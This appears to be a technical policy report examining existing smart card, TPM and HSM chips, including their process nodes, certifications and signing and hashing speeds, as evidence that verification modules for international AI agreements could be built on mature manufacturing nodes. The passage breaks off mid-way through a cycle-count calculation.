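# Smart cards, TPMs and hardware security modules as evidence for treaty verification chips on mature process nodes

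## What secure chips do and what a treaty verification module would need

A secure chip is an integrated circuit that stores cryptographic keys and computes with them in places where an attacker may reach it. Bank cards, passports and most personal computers contain one, and banks keep their most valuable keys in larger devices that work on the same principle. Many of these chips are made on production lines that were state of the art ten to twenty-five years ago.

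Secure chips have recently become relevant to arms control. If rival states agreed to limit what they do with advanced AI, each would want evidence from inside the other's data centres. Several research groups have suggested getting it from a verification module, a small trusted device beside the AI hardware that would measure or check what that hardware does and sign the result. The module would operate on the territory and under the physical control of the state being inspected, called the host state. No treaty uses one yet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions one prototype, which works from high-resolution power measurements, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* planned its first design profile for late 2026. Because there is so little to test directly, the main evidence on whether states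 could build a module on older production lines comes from secure chips already in use.

### Three families

The chip in a smart card is a computer a few millimetres across, with a processor, memory and cryptographic circuits on one piece of silicon. It protects a secret key that the card's issuer stored on it. Its designers must assume that the attacker has the card, because a cardholder or thief who copied the key could clone the card. The chip has no box around it and usually no battery, so its security boundary is the surface of the silicon. Engineers call such a chip a secure element, and passports, SIM cards and phones also contain them.

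A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip built to an industry standard. Computer makers solder it to the main board or integrate it into another chip. It protects keys, such as the one that unlocks an encrypted disk, from malicious software and from anyone who steals the laptop. It also records which software the computer has started. Its security boundary excludes the main processor and the wires between the two, so the TPM records whatever the processor sends, even if it is false.

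A hardware security module (HSM) is a card or a rack-mounted box. Banks use HSMs to check PINs, and certificate authorities use them to sign website certificates. The expected attackers are intruders on the network and the owner's own staff, including technicians with a key to the machine room. In the best-protected models, the security boundary is a sealed enclosure containing sensors, and a battery keeps the sensors running so that the device can erase its keys when someone breaks in. Because the enclosure protects the chips inside, they can be fast, ordinary ones. Unlike a treaty module, an HSM also usually sits in a guarded room whose owner wants the device to stay secure.

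### Process nodes and what makes one mature

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres (nm). The number once corresponded to a physical dimension of the transistor and is now just a label, but a smaller number still means denser and usually faster circuits. If a circuit's length and width shrank in proportion to the number, a circuit at 40 nm would take up about a tenth of the area it needs at 130 nm, since (130/40)² ≈ 10.6. The 130 nm node reached volume production around 2001 and the 40 nm node around 2008.

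The Italian institute IAI notes that analysts often define legacy chips as those at 28 nm and above, while the leading edge is at 5 nm, 3 nm and soon 2 nm. Chips from 130 nm down to 40 nm are therefore well within the mature range. According to Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, factories can make legacy chips with an older generation of lithography machines (the tools that print circuit patterns onto silicon), but the densest processors need extreme ultraviolet machines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Taking on the World's Factory* reports that China trails in chips below 16 nm but dominates the market at 28 nm and above.

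Mature process nodes are attractive for a treaty because rival states could each make the module, or at least each understand how the other made it. Older chips should also be easier to inspect, because their features are larger and they have fewer layers to strip away and photograph. However, they are slower than newer chips and larger for the same function.

### Five cryptographic operations

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fixed-length value, 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A state that hands over the hash of a log today is therefore committed to that log. If inspectors ask for the log next year, they can recompute the hash and see whether anyone has altered the log.

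Encryption hides data from anyone without the key. The version that matters most here is AES-GCM, which also lets the recipient detect changes. It works in counter mode. From a secret key *K*, a one-time number *N* and a block counter *i*, the device computes a block of pseudorandom bits, and it combines that block with the data by exclusive-or:

*Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E_K(N, i)*

Here *P* is the plain data and *C* the encrypted data. Since the pseudorandom bits do not depend on the data, a circuit can prepare them in advance and many circuits can work in parallel, so encryption adds almost no delay. If a device uses the same *N* twice under the same key, the pseudorandom bits cancel out and *C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′*, which leaks information about both messages. Reuse can also let an attacker forge new messages. A module that encrypts therefore needs a reliable counter or random number generator.

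To make a digital signature, a device uses a private key that never leaves it, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the signature. In practice, the device hashes the message first and signs only the hash. Signing requires slow arithmetic on very large numbers, but the time it takes doesn't depend on the length of the message, while hashing and encryption take longer for longer messages.

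Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own identity, software or measurements. The inspector sends a fresh random number, and the device signs it together with a hash of its firmware (the low-level code that runs it). The random number stops the host state from replaying an old answer. The inspector compares the hash with a reference value for the agreed firmware. A TPM does something similar for the computer around it. Each time a program starts, the TPM updates a running record *R* by the rule *R ← H(R ‖ H(program))*, where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software that starts later cannot undo an earlier entry.

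Secure boot is stricter. At each stage of start-up, the device checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of code and runs it only if the signature is valid. Devices with rollback protection also reject old versions, so an attacker cannot reinstall signed firmware with a known flaw.

### What a verification module would do

The most detailed design for a module attached to AI hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne divide it into two parts. A guarantee processor monitors an AI accelerator (the specialised processor that trains and runs models) and checks its use against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both from physical tampering. The guarantee processor can then sign a certificate that the accelerator was used within the rules, which the owner can show without revealing the model or the data. The guarantee processor also needs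 a reliable clock and a random number generator, and it should accept new rules only when the designated parties have approved them.

In the strongest version, the guarantee processor, or a component it controls, sits on the accelerator's only data path, an arrangement Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. It encrypts all data leaving the enclosure and controls which other accelerators can decrypt it. Each node generates a random session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the approved accelerators and sends it to them. The module could therefore limit how many chips take part in a training run without analysing the run itself.

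The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that it shows afterwards that someone opened it, or tamper-responsive, so that it reacts to tampering by erasing keys or permanently disabling the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verification, provided that nobody could open a large number of devices unnoticed. Guarantees about future behaviour need a tamper-responsive enclosure, since a state could otherwise break it open openly and keep using the accelerator.

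Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put less intelligence beside the accelerator. They describe two kinds of device outside the AI chips:

- Network taps would log a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers.
- Analog sensors would log power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.

Trusted computers, on the site or elsewhere, would then compare the logs with what the host state had declared. They would check whether the traffic recorded by taps fits the declared work, or use sensor readings to check whether that work accounts for all the energy and chip time. The device could be simple, but the host state would need to be confident that it hides no means of espionage or sabotage, and the other side would need to be confident that nobody has altered its readings.

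*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places the tap at the edge of the data centre, where a gateway would hash all traffic in and out. The host state would keep the original data, and inspectors could later challenge records at random. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* challenges catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, so 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing a host state that misreports one record in a thousand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more limited task, in which a chip or an added processor proves roughly where it is by how fast it responds to servers around the world. Anyone who extracted its private key could fake the location.

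Most of this work reduces to five jobs.

| Job | Why a module needs it | Existing devices that do something close |
|---|---|---|
| Hold keys | Every later claim depends on a private key that nobody can copy | All three families |
| Sign reports | Certificates, sensor logs and location proofs have to be authentic | All three families |
| Attest its own firmware | Both sides need to know that the agreed code is running | Some HSMs and secure elements; a TPM mainly reports on the computer around it |
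| Hash or encrypt a data stream | Taps, gateways and interlocks handle live traffic | HSMs and network cards; smart cards only in small amounts |
| Detect tampering | The host state has the device in its hands | HSM enclosures; sensors on smart card chips |

Petrie and Aarne would also like a guarantee processor that could recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, which the list leaves out. This would take a substantial processor, and smart cards and TPMs provide no evidence about whether it can be done.

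Not every treaty design depends on a module. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found verification devices outside the chip in four of them. The other four rely on measures such as inspectors, licensing and limits on hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues make one of the four proposals that include devices, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they installed narrow-purpose verification hardware and built a data centre that both sides had checked.

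### From existing chips to a treaty module

The argument for mature nodes is that secure chips that hold keys, sign and resist tampering exist at those nodes, so states can build a verification module at one too. Petrie and Aarne reason similarly, though without mentioning nodes, when they suggest that existing TPM processor designs could meet at least a minimal version of their requirements.

The premise covers only what the chips do, but the conclusion also depends on how fast they do it, who attacks them and who made them, all of which would change under a treaty.

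**Speed.** A bank card signs one short message per purchase, and a module that signs a power reading every few seconds would do little more work. But a tap on a server's network connection may have to handle about 100 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between an Nvidia H100 accelerator and the wider network would take about 0.5% of that chip's computing power, but the H100 is made on a far denser process than 40 nm. Baker and colleagues propose sampling the traffic to reduce the load. The speed gap between existing secure chips and a treaty module therefore depends on the job, and there may be no gap for signing alone.

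Thieves and fraudsters who attack smart cards have limited budgets and need to make a profit. A state hosting a treaty verification module would have it in its own building for years, with national laboratories available and a strategic reason to use them. Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features mixed at best. One expert told them that researchers had broken every HSM they got hold of. However, Baker and colleagues use "HSM" for any part of a chip reserved for security, and their example is a TPM, so the remark may not apply to dedicated hardware security modules.

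In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that governance hardware should aim for reliable evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspections do, and that absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. That helps if every attack leaves a mark, but an attacker who reads out a private key without leaving a trace can sign false reports from an enclosure that passes inspection.

A bank chooses its card supplier and trusts it, but a state in a treaty has reason to suspect a hidden flaw in any module the other state makes. A secure chip's manufacturer normally signs its firmware updates and supplies the reference values for attestation, so a hostile manufacturer could undermine both without tampering with the cryptography. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviewed ways to check a chip's design and fabrication and found that no single technique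 gives sufficient protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing scans of randomly chosen chips against it, or running the same code on three processors from different makers and taking the majority result.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem. In their gateway, each side relies only on its own processors, and passive optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The host state can confirm that only hashes leave, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered them. This works for hashing traffic, where both sides can observe the input and the output. The design also assumes that the data centre has no other outside connection, so much of the trust shifts from the chip to the physical security of the building. The inspectors' hash processor would still be in the host state's data centre, where it would have to resist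 tampering like any other module.

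## Which process nodes existing secure chips use, and why

Most smart card chips with a published process node are at 90 nm or 40 nm, and the newest, since 2022, are at 28 nm. The nodes used for TPMs are harder to find. This comparison excludes HSMs because the chips inside their enclosures can be made on any process.

Most of the certificates below follow Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories examine security products and national bodies certify them. Its Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, and a plus sign means the product met some requirements beyond its level.

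### How to find out a chip's node

Information about a secure chip's process node usually comes from its manufacturer. NXP, a Dutch chip company, states in a data sheet that it makes its SmartMX2 card chips in 90 nm CMOS, the standard technology for digital circuits. For a next-generation chip, NXP's *SmartMX3 P71D321* lists "CMOS40", the company's name for a 40 nm process. Such statements are probably reliable, since customers and competitors could check them. But they give a skewed sample, because companies announce a node when it is new, while chips made on older lines keep selling without a press release.

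The alternative is a teardown, in which an analyst removes the package, cuts through the chip, measures the transistors and wiring under an electron microscope, and compares them with known processes. TechInsights' *Renesas R7F702301BEBBA-C_BC6 TSMC 28nm Embedded Flash Advanced Memory Essentials* identified the process in a Renesas microcontroller this way, down to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's variant of 28 nm. That chip is not a secure element, but the method is the same. According to its public summary, Yole SystemPlus' *Infineon OPTIGA TPM SLI 9670* provides similar photographs, measurements and manufacturing steps for a TPM used in cars, but the summary does not give the node. Treaty partners would presumably want teardowns because they do not depend on the maker's word. A teardown destroys the chip, so partners could test only a sample and would have to infer the process used in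 the rest.

### The chips

The German company Infineon has published the longest record of the nodes its secure chips use. Infineon (2007) reported that its factories had made chips with 130 nm embedded flash (rewritable memory on the same silicon as the processor) in volume since early 2006, including chips for cards. Infineon (2010) introduced the SLE 77, a 90 nm chip for bank cards. The German security agency BSI gave an EAL6+ certificate to a 90 nm flash version of the SLE 78, for passports and contactless payment, according to Evertiq's *Infineon claims Flash first*. Infineon's *CARTES & IDentification 2011* (2011) announced samples of 65 nm chips meant first for SIM cards. The 40 nm SLC3x family for payment and identity cards, which Silicon Trust describes, followed in 2019. Infineon (2023) presented the 28 nm TEGRION family, whose first member had gone on sale in November 2022.

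The oldest 40 nm secure chip in the table below is the ST33J2M0, which STMicroelectronics (2015) announced in November 2015 with 2 MB of flash for running several applications. STMicroelectronics (2019) used the same node for the ST31P450, a chip for bank and identity cards. According to STMicroelectronics' *ST31P450*, two factories make the chip on 12-inch wafers, so production does not depend on a single site.

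In 2012 Samsung had a 90 nm chip for bank cards. The chip itself was certified at EAL5+, so the headline of SecureIDNews' *Samsung receives EAL7 security assurance for smart card IC* (2012) overstates its certification. The French company Trusted Labs had spent nine months verifying the secure design mathematically and developing tests for the chip's memory protection unit, the circuit that controls which program can reach which memory. The French agency ANSSI was still validating the EAL7 results when the article appeared.

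Process nodes are harder to find for TPMs than security certificates are. Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB 9672 TPM2.0* lists EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.4, which means resistance to attackers of moderate ability. STMicroelectronics lists its ST33KTPM at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis in Common Criteria. NIST's *Certificate #5103* also places the ST33KTPM at level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton (2015) announced that its NPCT6xx had reached EAL4 augmented and level 1 of the older FIPS 140-2. The ST33KTPM shares a series name with the 40 nm ST33J2M0 and may share its process, but a name is weak evidence. Without a teardown or a statement from the maker, we can learn little from TPMs about what is possible at a particular node.

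| Chip | Use | Node | Year | Certificate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon SLE 77 | Bank cards | 90 nm | 2010 | EAL5+ | Infineon |
| Infineon SLE 78, flash version | Passports, contactless payment | 90 nm | 2011 or later | EAL6+ | Evertiq |
| Samsung 264 KB flash chip | Bank cards | 90 nm | 2012 | EAL5+; EAL7 results awaiting validation | SecureIDNews |
| NXP SmartMX2-P40 | Payment and government cards | 90 nm | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | NXP |
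| Infineon 65 nm flash chips | SIM cards | 65 nm | 2011 (samples) | Unconfirmed | Infineon |
| ST33J2M0 | Secure element for several applications | 40 nm | 2015 | Unconfirmed | STMicroelectronics |
| ST31P450 | Bank and identity cards | 40 nm | 2019 | Unconfirmed | STMicroelectronics |
| Infineon SLC3x | Payment and identity cards | 40 nm | 2019 | Unconfirmed | Silicon Trust |
| NXP SmartMX3 P71D321 | Payment cards, passports | 40 nm | Unconfirmed | EAL6+ | NXP |
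| Infineon TEGRION SLC26P | Payment cards | 28 nm | 2022 | EMVCo (the card networks' scheme) | Infineon |
| Infineon SLB 9672 | TPM for PCs | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | EAL4+, AVA_VAN.4 | Infineon |
| ST33KTPM | TPM | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | EAL4+, AVA_VAN.5; FIPS 140-3 level 2 | STMicroelectronics, NIST |
| Nuvoton NPCT6xx | TPM for PCs | Unconfirmed | 2015 | EAL4 augmented; FIPS 140-2 level 1 | Nuvoton |

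"Unconfirmed" does not mean secret. Several of these chips very likely have certificates that their announcements leave out.

The table gives strong evidence for 90 nm and 40 nm, weaker evidence for 65 nm, and only indirect evidence for 130 nm. Infineon made card chips on its 130 nm process, but the table has no certified chip at that node. Someone proposing a 130 nm module can therefore cite a suitable process, but would still need to find a chip that has passed a demanding evaluation.

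### Why embedded flash sets the pace

When the power is off, a secure chip has to keep its private key, its software, and counters that must never go backwards. Older card chips kept their software in mask ROM, which the factory writes permanently into the silicon, and used rewritable memory for the rest. Flash can hold all three. Infineon told customers that flash would cut production lead times by more than half compared with mask ROM, because a card manufacturer could load its own software onto a standard chip.

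A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that traps electric charge. To write a bit, the chip pushes electrons through a thin insulator into that layer, and the trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. The insulator must hold the charge for ten years or more, so designers cannot keep thinning it as they shrink the rest of the circuit. Writing also takes a higher voltage than small logic transistors can withstand, so the factory has to build sturdier transistors alongside them.

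Building flash memory into a chip takes extra masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines print from. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits*, an article from about 2018 on chips for cars, Sam Geha of the memory maker Cypress said flash adds 8 to 13 masks at 40 nm and 9 to 18 at 28 nm. Below 28 nm, manufacturers switch to finFETs, transistors shaped like thin upright fins, and Geha thought flash could not be combined with them. Renesas had already shown a working flash cell on a 16/14 nm finFET process in research papers, but did not expect to sell it before 2023.

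Flash at 28 nm is difficult but possible. Microchip's *SST and UMC Announce Immediate Availability of 28nm SuperFlash® Gen 4* (2026) reported that a 28 nm flash process for car chips was ready for production and needed far fewer extra masks than competing 28 nm versions. It was aimed at customers still making chips at 40 nm.

The dates fit this explanation. Infineon's 130 nm flash came about five years after ordinary 130 nm chips, and STMicroelectronics announced its 40 nm secure element about seven years after ordinary 40 nm chips. Makers of secure chips do not seem to have been slower than other users of flash. When Infineon (2013) agreed with the manufacturer GlobalFoundries to develop 40 nm flash, it planned to qualify security chips in late 2015 and to start making car chips in 2017. But Infineon's own 40 nm card family did not come out until 2019, so the plan may have slipped.

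A state with a 40 nm production line therefore may not have the 40 nm embedded flash that a treaty module would need. Even Infineon and TSMC, both experienced companies, began their 65 nm embedded flash partnership in 2009 and scheduled qualification for late 2012. A state could instead license the process, as IBM did with Infineon's 130 nm embedded flash in 2007. But rival states seem unlikely to license a process to each other for a device that each suspects the other of sabotaging.

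A module could also do without embedded flash, because its enclosure can hold a separate memory chip next to the processor, while a bank card has room for only one chip. Semiconductor Engineering describes carmakers weighing the same arrangement, which takes more board space and power and may add delay and security problems. The processor in a treaty module would have to encrypt everything it stored on the memory chip. It would also have to detect replay, in which the host state copies the chip's contents and later restores the old copy, for example to reset a counter. Both tasks require a little protected memory in the processor itself, such as one-time fuses for a key and battery-backed memory for the latest counter value. This would be harder to design than a card chip, but the designers could choose a process node to suit the processor's logic.

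### Cost, sensors and long product lives

A smaller node fits more chips on each wafer. Infineon gave this as the advantage of its 65 nm chips, together with the move from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers. STMicroelectronics linked its 40 nm process to a small, cheap chip. Neither company claimed that the node itself made the chip more secure.

*The role of cost in the integration of security features* (Anagnostopoulos, 2021) estimates the cost of a card chip. Anagnostopoulos wrote it in 2013–14 while a student employed by a card-chip company, and the figures are rough. It assumes a 90 nm chip of about 10 mm², made on a 300 mm wafer that costs €2,250. The wafer holds about 6,850 chips, of which 90% work, so the silicon in each good chip costs 36.5 cents. Testing adds 15 cents and packaging 8, and after a few final rejects the total is about 60 cents.

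Moving the same circuit from 90 nm to 65 nm would reduce its area to (65/90)² ≈ 52% if it shrank perfectly. At the same wafer price, that would save about 17 cents a chip, or €17 million on 100 million cards. The real saving would be smaller because wafers on a newer process cost more and some of the circuit does not shrink, but a card company can still recover the cost of a new design. On 10,000 treaty modules, the same shrink would save €1,700, which would not pay for the new masks. The financial case for staying on an old node is therefore stronger for a module made in small numbers than for a bank card.

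Even for cards, a larger node can be cheaper. In 2017, two years after the first 40 nm chip in the table, the Microchip subsidiary SST released a new 110 nm flash process and offered it to smart card makers as a way to keep costs down. ELE Times' *SST’s 3rd-Gen SuperFlash Non-Volatile Memory on 110nm CMOS* (2017) attributes the low cost to 8-inch wafers, which many older factories process.

Masks also cost less at older nodes, so manufacturers can afford to produce variants of a chip. Infineon's *Public Security Target M7893 B11* (2022), which sets out Infineon's claims for one EAL6+ card chip, describes several mask sets for a single certified design. One metal layer comes in three versions for different antennas, and another layer varies with the package. Infineon states that the differences do not affect security. Inspectors comparing a sampled chip with a reference image would still need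 to know which variant they had, or they might mistake a harmless difference for tampering. A treaty could avoid this problem by allowing only one mask set.

Analogue circuits probably gave makers another reason to stay on older nodes. Card chips use them to detect light and unusual voltages or temperatures, and contactless cards also use them to draw power from the reader through an antenna. The size of these circuits depends largely on the accuracy or power they need, so they shrink less than digital logic. This is a general argument about analogue design, and Infineon did not mention it when announcing its 90, 65 and 28 nm chips.

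Secure chips also stay on sale for a long time. Future Electronics' *TPM 2.0 security chip provides comprehensive protection for industrial equipment* lists one version of the ST33KTPM with a 20-year product life. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a specific hardware version, so moving a chip to another node requires a new design and a new evaluation. The maker has little reason to do either unless the volume is large.

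### The move to 28 nm and 22 nm

Infineon's TEGRION family shows that the industry has not settled permanently at 40 nm. Its first member, the SLC26P, went into volume production within months of its release. Infineon emphasises the chip's speed, saying that a payment card with it completes a contactless transaction in 155 milliseconds, about half the 300 that card networks allow. The gain over the previous node looks modest, since Infineon and STMicroelectronics both quote times under 200 milliseconds for their 40 nm chips, although the tests may have differed. A later member, the SLC27G, has up to 584 KB of memory and runs at 100 MHz. Silicon Saxony's *Infineon* (2025) reported in June 2025 that the BSI was evaluating the SLC27G for EAL6+.

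There is less evidence at 22 nm. The French company Tiempo Secure has put its TESIC secure element on GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process, according to MRAM-Info. TESIC is a design that other companies can license and build into their own chips, so this demonstrates that the circuit works at 22 nm, but no product comparable to TEGRION uses it yet.

TESIC uses magnetic memory (MRAM), which stores a bit as a direction of magnetisation. Resistive memory (RRAM) stores it as the electrical resistance of a thin layer. Factories can build both in the wiring layers above the transistors, which avoids much of the trouble flash causes at small nodes. Infineon is moving a family of car chips from 28 nm flash to resistive memory for this reason, eeNews Europe reported, and a 2025 survey on SemiWiki describes flash as poorly suited to nodes of 28 nm and below. As the new memories spread, the main technical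 reason for keeping secure chips at 40 nm will weaken.

Post-quantum cryptography may be adding to the pressure to use smaller nodes, because algorithms meant to withstand future quantum computers need more memory than current ones. ML-DSA-65, the middle version of the main US standard for post-quantum signatures, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. Signing also uses a matrix of 30 polynomials with 256 coefficients each. At four bytes per coefficient, the matrix takes up about 30 KB, which is a lot for a card chip, whose working memory is often only tens of kilobytes. The chip can generate the matrix piece by piece instead, but signing then takes longer. A smaller node would help because working memory shrinks well with the node.

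Makers have not said that they moved to smaller nodes to support post-quantum algorithms, though. Infineon's announcement of TEGRION is about speed, efficiency and ease of development. All About Circuits describes a new STMicroelectronics phone chip that supports post-quantum algorithms, but attributes its larger memory to the need to hold payment cards, transit passes and car keys together. Samsung also has a post-quantum secure element, the S3SSE2A, which ANSSI certified at EAL5+, with some functions at EAL6+. Its node is unconfirmed, so it cannot show whether post-quantum algorithms require a smaller one.

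### Older nodes and security

Makers chose 90 nm and 40 nm for bank cards because of memory, cost and product life, not because those nodes are safer. A 90 nm Infineon chip and a 40 nm NXP chip both hold EAL6+ certificates, and Infineon sought the same level at 28 nm. This suggests that a maker can reach a given certificate level at any of these nodes and that the design matters more than the node.

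The larger features of chips on older nodes help inspectors, but they also make it easier for an attacker to find and probe a circuit. These chips have been on the market longer, so researchers have had more time to discover their weaknesses.

### Secure chips from China and Russia

Chinese companies already design secure chips that pass the same kind of evaluation as European ones. Tongxin Micro sells the TMC-E9, an eSIM chip (a SIM built permanently into a phone or car) with up to 2 MB of memory. GSMA's *Industry's Fastest* lists the chip as having an EAL6+ certificate, a level 2 certificate under a Chinese national scheme, and approval from the Chinese card network UnionPay. Goodix, another Chinese chip designer, obtained EAL6+ for a secure element in 2024, as IoT Insider reported. The certificate was issued under SOG-IS, an agreement among European certification bodies. Goodix was therefore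 willing to open a security design to a laboratory working under European rules, at least when it had a commercial reason. This is a useful precedent for mutual inspection, although a state might be less willing than a company.

The process nodes of both chips are unconfirmed. The TMC-E9 has as much memory as the 40 nm ST33J2M0, so it may use a similar node.

It is also unclear who makes the wafers, which matters more for a treaty. Infineon designs its chips in Germany but arranged to have its 65 nm chips made with TSMC and its 40 nm chips with GlobalFoundries, at first in Singapore. A chip designed in China could likewise be made in a foreign factory. Tongxin says its production is its own, but the certification it cites covers personalisation, the step in which a company loads each chip with its individual keys and data. These products are good evidence that China can design a secure element,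 but they don't show whether it can make one without foreign help.

The chips that Mikron makes for cards on Mir, Russia's national payment system, and the TPMs from Nationz in China might show that a rival state can build its own module. To count either as evidence, one would need to know the process node, who made the wafers, and which laboratory, if any, had tried to break the chip.

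## How fast smart cards, TPMs and hardware security modules are

A recent smart card or TPM makes roughly 15 to 40 digital signatures a second and hashes at most about a megabit of data a second. The fastest HSMs make thousands of signatures a second. Even at the fastest TPM's hashing rate, hashing all the traffic on a 100-gigabyte-per-second connection would take more than 700,000 chips. For a treaty module, it matters whether cards and TPMs are slow because of their process nodes or because their buyers never needed anything faster.

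### Measured speeds

Speed tests usually cover two kinds of signature. ECDSA P-256 uses elliptic curves and is common in newer systems, while RSA-2048 is older and needs arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers.

The largest public collection of card speeds comes from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, which lists about 40 cards. A card has no timer that a program can read, so an external PC has to do the timing, and its measurements include the time needed to move data in and out of the card. To remove that time, Svenda, Kvasnovsky and colleagues, in *JCAlgTest*, run the test program once with the cryptographic operation switched off and once with it switched on, and subtract the first time from the second. The subtraction produced negative times for several of Infineon's SECORA cards, so the comparison below omits those cards.

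wolfSSL's *wolfTPM (TPM 2.0)*, the documentation of an open-source TPM library, gives speed test results for TPMs from several makers. The times include sending data between the computer and the TPM, so they make TPMs look slower relative to the cards.

Most speed figures for HSMs come from their makers. Thales rates the fastest Luna 7 models at about 10,000 RSA-2048 signatures or about 20,000 P-256 signatures a second. Marvell advertises up to a million operations a second for its LiquidSecurity 2 card, but "operations" can include encrypting a short message, which takes far less work than signing. The card uses one of Marvell's OCTEON processors, which the company also sells for network equipment.

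The table also has a row for a security block inside a microcontroller, which falls between a TPM and an HSM. Microchip's *12.2 Performance*, a page from a chip manual, lists its speeds. Microchip calls the block an HSM, but it has no tamper-detecting enclosure of its own.

| Device | Node | Milliseconds per P-256 signature | P-256 signatures per second | RSA-2048 signatures per second | SHA-256, megabits per second | AES-128, megabits per second | Source |
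|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXP J2A080 card | Unconfirmed | 142 | 7 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Masaryk University |
| Infineon SLE 78 card | Unconfirmed | No result | No result | 7 | 0.06 | 0.85 | Masaryk University |
| NXP J3H145 card | 90 nm | 59 | 17 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.21 | Masaryk University |
| NXP P71D321 card | 40 nm | 33 | 30 | 18 | 0.24 | 1.05 | Masaryk University |
| Microchip ATTPM20 TPM | Unconfirmed | 59 | 17 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.12 | wolfSSL |
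| Infineon SLB 9670 TPM | Unconfirmed | 69 | 15 | 6 | 1.1 | Not supported | wolfSSL |
| Infineon SLB 9672 TPM, fast bus | Unconfirmed | 36 | 28 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.70 | wolfSSL |
| Infineon SLB 9673 TPM, slow bus | Unconfirmed | 72 | 14 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | wolfSSL |
| STMicroelectronics ST33KTPM | Unconfirmed | 25 | 40 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.42 | wolfSSL |
| Microchip security block | Unconfirmed | 2.9 | 345 | No result | 1,010 | 1,070 | Microchip |
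| Thales Luna 7 HSM, fastest models | Unconfirmed | No result | About 20,000 | About 10,000 | No result | No result | Thales |

The card figures for hashing and encryption come from 256-byte inputs, so they include the time needed to start each operation. Longer inputs would probably take less time per byte.

An HSM that makes 20,000 signatures a second works on many requests at once, so a single request may still take several milliseconds. Designers of a treaty module could also process requests in parallel at any process node by putting several signing circuits on a chip, or several chips in an enclosure.

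Smart cards and TPMs are similar enough in speed that one can substitute for the other. Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel (*simTPM*, 2019) wrote TPM software for an ordinary SIM card and found that it ran at a speed comparable to that of hardware TPMs.

Chinese TPMs appear to be in the same range. wolfSSL measured the Z32H330 from Nations Technologies (also called Nationz) at 47 kilobytes a second for AES-128 in a common encryption mode, compared with 51 for the ST33KTPM. The test doesn't show who manufactured the Chinese chip or at what node.

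### What a smaller node did for NXP's cards

Two NXP cards have known nodes, which allows a rare comparison within one company. The J3H145 uses a chip from the 90 nm SmartMX2 generation, and the P71D321 is its 40 nm successor. The newer card encrypts about five times as fast, makes RSA signatures almost four times as fast and makes elliptic-curve signatures 1.8 times as fast, but it hashes only about 5% faster.

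The four operations did not speed up by similar amounts, as they should have if the process node determined their speed. NXP's engineers seem to have redesigned some circuits and left hashing roughly as it was, perhaps because a card rarely hashes more than a few hundred bytes.

Security processors on much newer nodes can also be slow. In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) collected data from 78 versions of TPM firmware by six vendors, normally timing each operation 1,000 times. They tested two AMD processors containing Pluton, a security processor that Microsoft designed with AMD and other chip companies. One ran AMD's firmware and the other ran Microsoft's. AMD makes these chips at 6 nm and below, yet the one with AMD's firmware took about 135 milliseconds for its fastest operation, returning random bytes. AMD's earlier TPMs, which ran as software on the main processor, needed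 less than 3 milliseconds.

Firmware probably explains much of this. An AES operation took a median of 210 milliseconds with AMD's firmware and 26 with Microsoft's, but generating an RSA key took 414 milliseconds with AMD's and 2,129 with Microsoft's. Svenda and colleagues suspect that AMD's firmware generates RSA keys outside Pluton, on a faster processor, which would expose the private key to a less protected part of the chip. A surprisingly fast result can therefore be a warning sign, so inspectors who time a sealed module should also ask where the work takes place.

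### Clock speed and power

Smart cards spend most of their signing time on arithmetic, which they do slowly because their clocks are slow. According to Svenda and colleagues, a typical card runs at 20 to 50 MHz internally and has less than 10 KB of working memory. A desktop processor runs at several thousand megahertz.

A P-256 signature takes about 500 steps on the elliptic curve. Each step takes about ten multiplications of 256-bit numbers, so the chip needs about 5,000 multiplications per signature. A circuit that handles 32 bits at a time splits each number into eight pieces. It needs 8 × 8 = 64 small multiplications for the product and about as many again to bring the result back to 256 bits, so each 256-bit multiplication takes about 130 clock cycles.

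*5,000 × 130 = 650,000 cycles*

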